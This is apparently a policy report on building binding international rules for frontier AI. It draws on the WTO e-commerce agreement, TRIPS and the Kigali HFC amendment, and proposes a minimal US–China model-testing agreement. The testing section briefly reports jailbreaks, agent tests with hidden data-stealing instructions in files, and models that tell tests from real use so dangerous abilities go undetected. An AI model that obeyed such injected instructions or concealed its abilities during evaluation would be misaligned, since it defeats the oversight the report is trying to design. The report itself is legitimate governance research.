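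The United States does not object to clubs as such. The ambassador said in May that any future WTO negotiations would have to be among willing members, and the United States formed its own group. Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses* reports that the group's 19 members promised not to charge each other duties on electronic transmissions. Governments that agree on duty-free electronic transmissions are thus in two clubs.

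### Why TRIPS succeeded where electronic commerce struggled

Countries lose little by staying out of the electronic commerce agreement. Under its terms, it creates neither obligations nor rights for WTO members that have not accepted it. Its parties could start charging duties on downloads from countries outside it, but this is a weak threat to India, South Africa or Bangladesh, which wanted the worldwide ban on such duties to end so that they could charge them too. The United States also has little to fear. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* says that nearly all its major trading partners have already promised not to tax American digital transmissions.

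The founders of the WTO were also in a stronger legal position than its members are now, because they were creating a new organization and could set the conditions for joining. The consensus rule they wrote now lets any member keep a new agreement out of the WTO. Pakistan told other members that it did not object to the substance of the electronic commerce agreement, but to the use of WTO staff and procedures without general consent. India said the arrangement could set a precedent for the whole organization. In September it proposed safeguards for deals among some members, though Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) leaves open whether its resistance was softening.

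Even so, the agreement may soon bind its participants, including China if it ratifies. China also chose to join the talks without anyone threatening its trade, which suggests that a rival may join a club's negotiations to influence the result. But the rules require little that governments would find painful, and many articles only require them to "endeavour" to do something.

### What could take the place of market access in AI

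TRIPS worked because the United States and Europe could withhold access to their markets and were willing to grant it to countries that complied. A frontier AI club would need a comparable benefit to grant or withhold. It would also have to meet Gruber's other condition, that members benefit even if outsiders never join.

That condition is easier to meet for testing than for limits on computing power. If a club refused to admit untested models to its market, its members would get some protection whatever China did at home. A cap on computing power, however, would slow the members' own developers while a rival outside continued, and the members might be the first to leave. An American-led club therefore lacks go-it-alone power on computing limits, the issue where it most needs China.

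Advanced chips look like the strongest lever, because a few American and allied companies dominate their supply, and some proposals would make chip imports depend on treaty membership. Losing access would immediately hurt governments that want data centres but have no chip industry. It would hurt China less as its own industry improves. Suppose a government would lose 4 units of value a year under the treaty's restrictions, and imported chips are worth 10 units a year to it. If domestic chips are worth 5, staying out would lose it 5 units, so it should join, but if they are worth 7, staying out would lose it only 3, so it should not.

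Huawei already sells AI chips made in China, though the most advanced foreign chips perform better. The threat of losing access to foreign chips gives Beijing a reason to speed up the switch to domestic ones. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell them, which suggests that they valued independence above immediate access.

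Chips are also harder to offer as an incentive than market access was. The United States already denies China the best chips in order to stay ahead, so it would have to offer to sell them if China joined. In the 1980s, American companies wanted Brazil as a customer, and restoring its access to the American market was no sacrifice. But selling China the best chips would give up part of the lead that American officials want to protect. If Washington would refuse to sell them even after China signed, the chips would give China no reason to sign.

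Access to American models is a weaker lever. A company can cut off foreign users of a model that runs on its own servers, but those users can switch to Chinese open-weight models, so they lose only the difference in quality between the two. Open models do less to weaken the leverage that comes from chips, since a country still needs computing power to run them at scale.

Investment could matter to countries that want data centres, electricity supplies and skilled jobs, but a club would be competing with China and the Gulf states, which can also finance these. China itself has less need of foreign money.

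The closest parallel to TRIPS may be market access. Chinese AI companies want foreign customers, and a large group of rich countries could require tests of every model sold there. The EU AI Act already takes this approach within Europe. A Chinese company might then submit its commercial models to tests even if its government signed nothing. But the rule would not cover models used only in China, and free downloads would be hard to stop. China could also retaliate, for example by restricting rare earths again, whereas Brazil had no comparable leverage in 1988.

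These levers would therefore work best on countries that depend on foreign technology. Bringing those countries in could keep developers from moving to places with looser rules, but it would not secure the Chinese restraint that a worldwide limit requires.

### Is it fair to bring states in this way?

Critics of TRIPS argue that rich countries used their power to impose rules that mainly benefited themselves. The Corner House's *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* reports that citizens of developing countries held about 1% of the world's 3.5 million patents in the 1970s. It adds that South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and India were industrializing without a worldwide patent regime. Some policymakers in developing countries replied that they had accepted TRIPS in return for an agreement on agriculture. The Corner House answers that the agriculture agreement benefited developing countries far less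 than TRIPS benefited the United States and Europe.

The electronic commerce agreement has drawn a similar complaint about procedure. Jane Kelsey, a New Zealand law professor quoted by Third World Network, said its 66 supporters had made a "total mockery" of their claim to defend the multilateral system. In EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), the EU replies that the talks were open to every member and that the agreement imposes nothing on those that stay out. An AI club that withheld chips from outsiders could not claim to impose nothing on them.

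The stronger patents that TRIPS required move money from the countries that use inventions to the countries that own them, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would also protect people in countries outside the club. Rich countries already had most of the laws that TRIPS required, but strict rules on frontier models would restrict their own leading companies first. This defence of the club holds only if its rules are limited to catastrophic risks. If the club also used them to keep new competitors out, its critics would be right to compare it with TRIPS. Giving countries a vote on the rules before cutting off their chip supply would make the pressure easier to justify, though it would also give them more chances to weaken the text.

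### What would settle the dispute

Once it takes effect, the electronic commerce agreement will be a modest test of whether a club can attract reluctant states with little pressure. It would suggest so if several of the seven objectors join within a few years, but if only the original supporters take part, that would strengthen the case that outsiders need to lose something by staying out.

The best evidence that a club can bring others into its AI rules would be a government that refused the club's testing rule, changed its law after losing access to chips or customers, and kept the new law after finding another supplier. Researchers would need to compare it with similar governments that depended less on the club, because some would have adopted tests anyway. Even a series of such cases among smaller countries would be weak evidence about China. Stronger evidence would be China agreeing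 to outside tests of models used within China in return for access that the club could credibly withhold and was prepared to grant.

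## Can one narrow issue get binding limits in a different venue? Evidence from climate

The founders of the WTO put patents into a large package that countries had to accept whole. Governments can instead take one issue out of a stalled negotiation and settle it in a venue where limits are possible. They did this with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that cool many refrigerators and air conditioners. Advocates of binding rules on frontier AI might likewise separate model testing or computing power from the rest of AI governance. Critics fear that this takes the easiest gains and leaders' attention away from the main negotiation.

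Which side is right depends on whether the whole package would have passed. Suppose a country would gain 3 from a limit on one issue and lose 2 from a limit on another. It would accept both together for a net gain of 1. If governments settle the first issue separately, the country keeps its gain of 3 and has no reason to accept the second limit. But if the country would lose 4 from the second limit, it would reject the package, and governments could get its agreement to the first limit only by separating the issues.

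### How an ozone treaty added to global warming

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country is a party. As the treaty phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), companies replaced them with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Under the treaty's values, a tonne of HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, warms the planet as much over a century as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because the older gases needed replacing, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

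Micronesia proposed in 2009 that the ozone treaty should limit HFCs too. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted a similar proposal every year from then on. At a meeting in Bali in 2011, 108 countries wanted to pursue the idea, but India, China and Brazil blocked formal talks. They said HFCs belonged in the UN climate negotiations, which were about to resume in Durban. Nobody expected the Durban talks to limit HFCs, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *India, China and Brazil thwart action on HFCs phase-out*. In 2013, India's chief delegate was still arguing that the amendment "does not belong under this forum", according to Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol*.

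The legal argument was reasonable, since HFCs do not deplete ozone and the climate convention already covered them. But it also suited Chinese industry. *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons* (Hart, 2013) explains that state-owned chemical companies had invested heavily in HFC plants that could not be converted to make replacements. The companies lobbied against the amendment, and a division between ministries made them harder to overrule. China's powerful planning agency regulated greenhouse gases and led the delegation to the climate talks, while the weaker environment ministry led the one to the ozone talks. The planning agency did not want to negotiate a climate issue in a venue where another ministry was in charge.

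Chinese producers also had a financial reason to prefer the climate venue. Under the Kyoto Protocol they earned emission credits by burning HFC-23, a by-product of making an older refrigerant.

### What the Obama–Xi agreement changed

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together to reduce HFCs, "using the expertise and institutions of the Montreal Protocol". The agreement, published by the White House as *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013), kept HFCs within the climate convention for accounting and reporting. Hart thought this link to the convention was the only way to win over China's planning agency. The agreement set no limits or dates, but it ended China's refusal to discuss HFCs under the Montreal Protocol. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a group under the protocol to consider an amendment, and G20 leaders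 endorsed similar wording.

Besides the summit, China had commercial reasons to move. *Growing Apart* (Yang 2023) compares China with India, drawing on interviews with negotiators and companies. China's manufacturers depended on exports, and their customers were turning away from HFCs. In 2011 the European Union banned HFC-134a in new car models, and it later stopped accepting the HFC-23 credits. Most large Chinese producers had begun working with foreign makers of replacements before the summit. Even so, the Chinese government accepted a production freeze starting in 2024, which was earlier than its industry wanted. Industries that together produced most of China's HFCs preferred a freeze starting between 2027 and 2029, or at least after 2024.

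India's producers sold mainly at home and felt less pressure. India still opposed formal talks in late 2013 and accepted the ozone venue only in September 2014, after Narendra Modi became prime minister. Yang found that outside pressure mattered less to Indian companies and officials than the suspicion that they would miss out on markets, technology and aid.

HFCs were no more harmful to the ozone layer in 2014 than in 2011, so the legal objection was as strong as before. Governments dropped it when their interests changed. This is good evidence that governments can argue over venue when they actually disagree about limits. It also supports the view that agreement between Washington and Beijing matters more than the venue, though India's slower change shows that the two could not decide for everyone.

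### The limits that governments accepted

On 15 October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, adopted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that sets binding limits on each country's production and consumption of HFCs. The table follows the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex F*. All cuts are measured from a baseline equal to the country's average HFC level in the reference years plus a share of its earlier HCFC baseline.

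| Countries | Reference years | Share of HCFC baseline added | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 15% | Cuts of 10% from 2019, 40% from 2024, 70% from 2029, 80% from 2034 and 85% from 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 25% | Cuts of 5% from 2020 and 35% from 2025, then the same as other developed countries |
| Most developing countries, including China and Brazil | 2020–2022 | 65% | Freeze from 2024; cuts of 10% from 2029, 30% from 2035, 50% from 2040 and 80% from 2045 |
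| India, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | 65% | Freeze from 2028; cuts of 10% from 2032, 20% from 2037, 30% from 2042 and 85% from 2047 |

India and the other countries in its group got more time partly because some replacements work less well in very hot climates. The separate schedules let governments agree on one treaty without having to follow the same timetable.

The amendment took effect in January 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. Both estimates depend on countries complying for decades, and both use a baseline in which HFC emissions almost triple by 2050. National laws would probably have prevented some of that growth without the amendment.

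The early record is encouraging. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. But the first target for developing countries, a freeze, was easy to meet. It limits a country's annual HFC use to what it used in the reference years plus 65% of its HCFC baseline. If both amounts were 100 units, measured by warming effect, the country could use 165 units of HFCs a year, 65% more than before. China's first cut does not begin until 2029.

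Setting reference years in the future also rewards a country for using more during those years. Consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022, the last reference year for most of them, though recovery from the pandemic could also explain the peak. A compute limit based on each country's future use would create the same incentive, and governments might respond by building data centres faster.

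### Why limits were possible

Four conditions made HFCs unusually suitable for a binding limit. The most obvious is that few countries produced them. China made about two-thirds of the world's supply, and China and India together accounted for 80% of emissions, so a treaty that included a handful of producers could control most of the problem.

Substitutes also existed for many uses, and a country could give up most HFCs without giving up cooling. No single chemical could replace HFCs everywhere, however. Some replacements were expensive and under patent, while cheaper ones such as propane required changes to the equipment. The American companies DuPont and Honeywell and the Japanese company Daikin made most of the new chemicals, so a limit would bring them business as well as costs.

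The ozone treaty already had a fund to help developing countries comply. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries. In November 2026 governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, which the Ozone Secretariat called adequate. During the talks, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the treaty's expert panel had estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The fund helped governments reach agreement, but it may not be large enough for the steeper cuts to come.

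Finally, countries that stay out will lose trade. The *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) bans parties from trading HFCs with non-parties from 2033. If 176 parties apply the ban, the other 22 will be able to trade HFCs only with each other. The ban has not started, so its effect so far comes from countries expecting to lose trade. National rules had an effect sooner. Climate Home News lists the spread of HFC controls in rich countries among the reasons for the agreement, along with more aid and years of American diplomacy.

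Governments could also amend the ozone treaty, which every country had already joined, instead of creating a new one. The treaty counts a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which is easier to record than leaks from millions of air conditioners.

Atmospheric measurements show more HFC-23 than countries' reports imply, a discrepancy scientists could detect without entering any factories. In 2026 governments responded by encouraging countries to share emissions data voluntarily, and they could not agree on new measures against illegal trade.

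### Did the separate deal drain the climate talks?

According to the UN Environment Programme, its head, Achim Steiner, welcomed the 2013 agreement but warned governments not to sideline carbon dioxide. There is little sign that they sidelined it. They concluded the Paris Agreement in December 2015, while the HFC talks were under way, and in the view of Climate Home News its success helped the Kigali negotiations. The Kigali Amendment also states that HFCs remain within the scope of the climate convention.

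HFCs were a small part of the climate problem, which limits what we can conclude from the case. Without the amendment, HFC emissions in 2050 would have equalled almost 8% of the world's total emissions in 2025. Negotiating HFCs separately left nearly all the important issues in the climate talks. An AI negotiation might lose more if governments settled testing separately, because testing is one of the few measures that both cautious and reluctant states might accept. Leaders could then claim to have dealt with catastrophic risk and put off a limit on computing power.

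### A rival club without limits

The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate shows that a small group of important countries is not enough to produce binding limits. The United States had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and in 2005 it joined Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea in announcing a partnership to develop and spread cleaner technology. Canada joined later. According to EBSCO's *Asia-Pacific Partnership (APP)*, the seven members produced about half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, but each chose its own goals and none accepted a binding target. The partnership ended in 2011.

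Supporters of the Asia‐Pacific Partnership judged it by a different standard. *Is the Asia‐Pacific Partnership a viable alternative to Kyoto?* (Kellow, 2010) argued that Kyoto had failed to secure commitments from important countries or deliver results among its members. The partnership worked industry by industry and brought the main emitters together in a small group where they could come to understand each other. That is a fair case for holding such talks. *The Asia‐Pacific Partnership* (Taplin and McGee, 2010) argued that the partnership could complement Kyoto only if it overcame many hurdles, including inadequate funding and the difficulty of assessing its emission cuts.

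The partnership does not seem to have drawn members away from Kyoto either. Australia ratified the protocol in December 2007, after a change of government, while it was still a partner. The Clean Energy Ministerial, a similar club that the United States started in 2010, outlasted the partnership. *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization* (Yu 2019) compares the two clubs and treats them as differing in their outputs and wider effects, but neither turned cooperation on technology into binding limits on emissions.

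### The same two presidents and a weaker result

In Beijing in November 2014, Obama and Xi repeated their 2013 method on a much larger issue by announcing national climate targets together. The United States aimed to cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China aimed for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Thirteen months later, almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement.

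The Paris Agreement is a treaty that obliges each party to submit an emission target every five years and report on its progress, but not to reach the target. American negotiators insisted in the final hours on changing one "shall" about emission targets to "should" because they wanted to avoid a Senate vote.

These two cases help separate the effect of a US–China deal from the effect of the issue. The same two leaders agreed in advance both times, but the treaties that followed set binding limits on HFCs and only voluntary targets for emissions as a whole. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of an economy, thousands of companies produce fossil fuels, and in 2015 many uses had no cheap substitute. The bilateral deals probably made both treaties easier to reach, but they did not determine how much the treaties required.

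The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it returned in February 2021. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, as the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records.

Earlier that month Trump had announced that the United States would leave the 1992 climate convention as well. No other country had announced that it would leave, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Just Security pointed out that the presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 left some doubt about whether he meant a formal exit, because it described withdrawal as ceasing to participate in or fund the bodies concerned. The formal notice followed on 27 February and takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so the United States was still legally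 a party in early December 2026.

After that date the convention's duties, such as reporting national emissions, will no longer bind the United States. A future president who wants to rejoin the Paris Agreement will first have to rejoin the convention, because only its members can belong to the agreement. Resources describes rejoining the convention as easy under international law but notes that the withdrawal raises legal questions at home, including whether the Senate would have to consent again.

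The United States was still a party to the Kigali Amendment in October 2026, along with China and India, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). The Senate had approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, but this does not explain why US membership lasted, because the Senate had also approved the climate convention. It more likely lasted because HFC limits affected few companies, some of which sold the replacements. US membership in a narrow treaty with its own venue thus survived, at least for a time, a political change that took the country out of the broader one.

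### Do the Kigali conditions hold for AI?

The table applies the six conditions to the two limits most relevant to frontier AI.

| Condition in the HFC case | Testing frontier models | Limiting computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Holds for now: most leading developers are American or Chinese | Holds for now: few companies make the most advanced chips |
| Acceptable substitutes | Mostly holds: a company can still sell a model that passes | Fails: training methods that need less computing power can produce equally dangerous models |
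| An existing fund for compliance | Fails | Fails |
| Trade measures against outsiders | Unknown: a large market could exclude untested models, but downloads are hard to stop | Unknown: withholding chips works on dependent countries, but perhaps not on China |
| A widely accepted treaty to amend | Fails | Fails |
| A quantity that others can check | Unknown: governments have not agreed on which results to compare | Unknown: operations are countable, but a state might hide a training run |

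The conditions are not equally important. A fund helped to win over developing countries in the ozone talks, but neither the United States nor China needs foreign aid to test AI models. Funding would matter more in a wider agreement, because poorer countries would need help to check test results for themselves.

The lack of an existing AI treaty to amend is a greater disadvantage. In 2016, ozone negotiators already had a secretariat, reporting rules and almost three decades of experience. An AI agreement would need all of these from the start, and the non-binding UN processes supply few of them.

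A compute cap and a testing requirement differ most clearly in the substitutes they leave available. A refrigerator with a new coolant keeps food cold and warms the planet less. Under a compute cap, the substitute is a more efficient training method, which gives a developer the same abilities for less computing power and so preserves the danger along with the benefit. A compute cap might also create no equivalent of Honeywell, a large company that profits as the limit becomes stricter. Testing is closer to the HFC case, because companies can keep their product if they make it safe enough to pass. But if no developer knew how to make its best model pass, a strict test would amount to a ban, and developers would resist it as one.

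One success is not enough to tell which of the six conditions were necessary. The Asia-Pacific Partnership also had only a few large members and achieved little, so having few large members is not sufficient. Most countries joined before the trade ban took effect, so perhaps a credible start date for a ban is enough to get countries to join.

### What would settle the dispute

The next few years will test whether the HFC limits restrain countries that would rather produce more. India's freeze begins in 2028, China's first cut in 2029 and the trade ban in 2033. If atmospheric measurements match the reported cuts, the case for moving a narrow issue to another venue will be much stronger than it is now, when it rests on ratifications and easy early targets.

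To find out whether such moves weaken the main negotiation, researchers would need to study failed attempts as well as successful ones. They could list issues that governments tried to take out of the climate talks, including emissions from ships and aircraft, which fall under separate UN agencies. For each issue, they would record whether binding limits followed and whether governments later cited the separate deal as a reason to refuse a wider one.

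In AI, the most useful evidence would be a binding agreement between the United States and China on a single subject, such as testing for one dangerous capability. The agreement would have helped if talks on other limits continued and officials reused its inspectors or definitions. If either government instead declared the problem solved and stopped negotiating, critics of such deals would have a strong example.

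## Could states agree on testing frontier models?

Testing should meet less resistance than a cap on computing power, because a company can still sell a model that passes a safety test. But a binding agreement would have to specify which models to test, for which dangers, and when. It would also have to settle who runs the tests, what access they get to the model, who sees the results, and what happens after a failure.

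Training compute is the simplest way to choose which models to test, and the EU AI Act uses it. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so an agreement should also cover any model that scores as well as one already selected.

The dangers need different tests. For biological weapons, testers can ask the model about laboratory steps that an attacker would have to get right. For cyberattacks, they can let the model try to break into a closed practice network. Loss of control depends on a model's tendencies, such as whether it obeys an order to stop, as well as its abilities, and testers can easily miss rare behaviour. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs on average would pass a 500-run test about 61% of the time.

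Every possible tester has a conflict of interest. A developer gains if its model passes, a national institute may want its own country's companies to do well, and a foreign institute might learn a rival's secrets.

Testing a model just before it goes on sale can be too late. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered an Australian government service during an internal exercise. For open-weight models, the last useful time to test is before the developer publishes the weights.

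How much a test reveals depends on the testers' access to the model. If they can use only the public version, a low score may mean that the model refused to help even though it could. Someone who stole the model could remove those refusals, so a full test needs a version without safeguards. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns in its title that giving evaluators access does not guarantee useful results. This also applies to the outside auditors American companies have promised to hire.

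### Sharing methods and holding back models

Governments that agree on a test method have little reason to abandon it secretly, because each can understand the other's results and neither gains by switching. They may argue over whose method to use, as the two states in the hold-out game argued over venues, but that is a coordination problem.

Small differences in how a test is run can reverse its result. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts to break into a practice network. A tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail, while a tester who allows 20 has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

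A duty to hold back a model that fails is harder, because a state may want to ignore the duty while its rival obeys it. In this example, each state has a model that failed a test. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state gains 1 by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. A penalty prevents this if its size multiplied by the chance of discovery is more than 1. With a penalty of 4, the chance of discovery must be above 25%. This is a problem of enforcement, and a shared method does not solve it. But if each state valued releasing alone at only 2, it would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

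### The network of government institutes

Nine countries and the European Union already cooperate on testing methods through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China and India are not members.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The British and American institutes had already dropped the word from their names. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network's mandate also shifted towards the science of measuring AI systems. This narrower purpose probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.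 The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute within the standards agency NIST, promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, according to NIST (2026).

The network has carried out three joint tests. The first tried out questions that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its ability in several languages. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates this test to November 2024.

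Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts in ten languages. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). Another model judged the answers, and people checked its judgments.

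Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, a model might give a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues based the results on a single run in each language and had few human checkers, so they call the findings indicative.

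The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), explains that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Singapore's part had 158 tasks in nine languages and used simulated tools to prevent real harm. When the request was malicious, the agent passed only if it refused outright. In other tasks, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, and the agent passed if it ignored or refused that instruction. Seah and colleagues cared more about how to test agents than about the scores.

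The network completed all three exercises in about eight months, which is good evidence that governments can agree on questions, translations and marking rules. The exercises are weaker evidence that governments could agree on tests for catastrophic risks. The third covered cyberattacks, but none covered biological weapons or loss of control, and none tested a new model before release. The United States does not appear among the participants in the second and third.

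Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, as the network completed its first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the document explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full abilities. Australia's Department of Industry, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), adds that the document covers automated evaluations, which score each answer without direct human judgement. It therefore leaves out an important kind of biological test, which measures how much a model helps people with laboratory work. The document is guidance, so it does not oblige anyone to hold back a model that does badly.

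### China's institutions and the European code

China's counterpart to the Western institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and at first it mainly represented China in discussions abroad. Chinese institutes do test for catastrophic risks. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and Western models that covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

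China can also legally keep a model off its market, because companies must register most public chatbots with the authorities before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer. But these checks deal mainly with content, including politics, so a foreign government could not treat a pass as evidence that a model would not help someone build a biological weapon.

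The European Union comes closest to a binding rule on testing frontier models. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way for developers to meet the AI Act's duties to evaluate the most capable models and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign its safety chapter must consider four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

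Signatories generally bring in outside evaluators, report to the EU's AI Office, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, though each company defines "acceptable" for itself. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. The Act applies whether or not companies sign, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers or order a model off the European market.

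The main legal gap is therefore in the United States, where the review process does not give the government power to block a release. China and the EU can both block releases within their own markets.

Scientists from both camps have gone further than their governments. Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others have signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Negotiators could turn this proposal into a test. But the scientists do not speak for their governments, and they would not lose out if a model were held back.

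### The exchange proposed in November 2026

The Straits Times reported that Scott Bessent, speaking at a dinner in New York before the Shenzhen summit, said he expected the US–China dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods. A Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), described this as an American hope. It quoted China's ambassador, Xie Feng, who also spoke at the dinner, on wider cooperation in trade and technology but not on testing.

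Neither government appears to have announced an exchange by early December. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview after the summit does not mention testing methods. Xinhua quoted Xi Jinping's call for closer "communication and coordination" on AI safety risks, which could include testing but does not mention it. Officials could still have exchanged technical papers privately.

Some in China had shown interest. In October a commentary by China Economic Net named better assessment of safety risks as a task for the dialogue. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the two countries' mistrust.

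Exchanging general guidance would achieve little, because China can already read what the network and NIST publish. It would be more useful for each government to explain privately what test result would make it consider a model too dangerous to release.

### Incompatible tests or a common method?

Separate groups are likely to develop tests whose results can't be compared if competition between venues blocks agreement, and to copy each other's methods if it helps. So far they have copied a good deal. The network's guidance builds on an American text, NIST AI 800-2, as NAAIMES (2026) acknowledges, so the United States shaped the common method even though it was apparently absent from two of the joint tests.

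Testers also copy material across the divide between the United States and China. In Singapore's part of the third exercise, 31 of the 158 tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of tests that researchers at Tsinghua University published. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used questions from Western researchers. Neither side needed a treaty or a shared venue, because the researchers had made their work public.

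However, public questions are poorly suited to a binding rule because developers may train on them, even by accident, which makes the scores less meaningful. The most sensitive tests stay secret, so others cannot copy them.

Governments can also use tests against a rival. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could download without the company's permission. CAISI found the models much easier to hijack than leading American ones, and measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The security findings may well be right, but Beijing has reason to doubt that CAISI is a neutral tester.

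The evidence fits the view that Washington and Beijing will decide whether to hold back models. The network's shared methods have not led either government to accept an international duty to stop a release.

### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

Besides exposing company secrets, testing can spread dangerous knowledge. Good test questions about making a pathogen more dangerous are partly a guide to the difficult steps, and a spy can learn from a failed test which model is worth stealing.

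*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), sets out the Canadian AI safety institute's principles, which are meant to make different evaluators' results comparable. According to UK AISI, the institute wants evaluators to be open about their aims and methods but to withhold sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks and questions about weapons. This compromise works well among allies who trust each other's institutes, but a rival may suspect that the withheld material hides a weak test.

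Governments could reduce that suspicion with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. Each government would test its own companies' models and send the other a hash of the full record without revealing its contents. In a dispute, a referee whom both accepted could inspect the record and use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it, though this would not prove that the test was any good. With an open-weight model, a hash could also confirm that the developer had published the same version that the institute tested. With a closed model, the other government would have to trust that the two versions were the same.

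The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. An agreement should therefore treat a pass as provisional and require a new test if later evidence contradicts it.

### A minimum agreement

The least demanding agreement worth having would require the United States and China to test their companies' models and warn each other of failures. Each country would still decide for itself what to do about a dangerous model.

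| Question | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Models above an agreed level of training compute, and any others that match their scores |
| Which dangers? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with political content excluded |
| Who tests? | A government institute in the developer's country |
| When? | Before public release or publication of the weights, and again after major changes |
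| What access? | A version without safeguards, with enough time and computing power for a thorough test |
| Who sees the results? | The other government receives a pass or fail for each danger and a hash of the full record |
| What follows a failure? | Notice to the other government within 72 hours, saying what the testing government will do |

Both institutes would also run the same harmless tests on the same open-weight models twice a year. If their scores differed widely, the institutes would know that a "fail" in one country did not mean the same thing as a "fail" in the other. The network's second exercise shows that this is practical, and neither side would have to hand over a secret model.

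Washington could start with companies that volunteer their models, but it could not guarantee compliance unless Congress required testing. The agreement would also miss models that developers use only internally, because another government could not easily tell when that use began.

A duty to hold models back could come later. The easiest version to enforce would be a fixed wait of perhaps 30 days between notifying the other government and releasing any covered model, whether or not the model had passed its tests. Unlike a failed test, which a government can hide, a release is public, so the chance of discovering a breach would be close to 100%. In the earlier example, a penalty slightly above 1 would then be enough. A month might not be long enough to make a dangerous model safe, but it would give the other government time to prepare.

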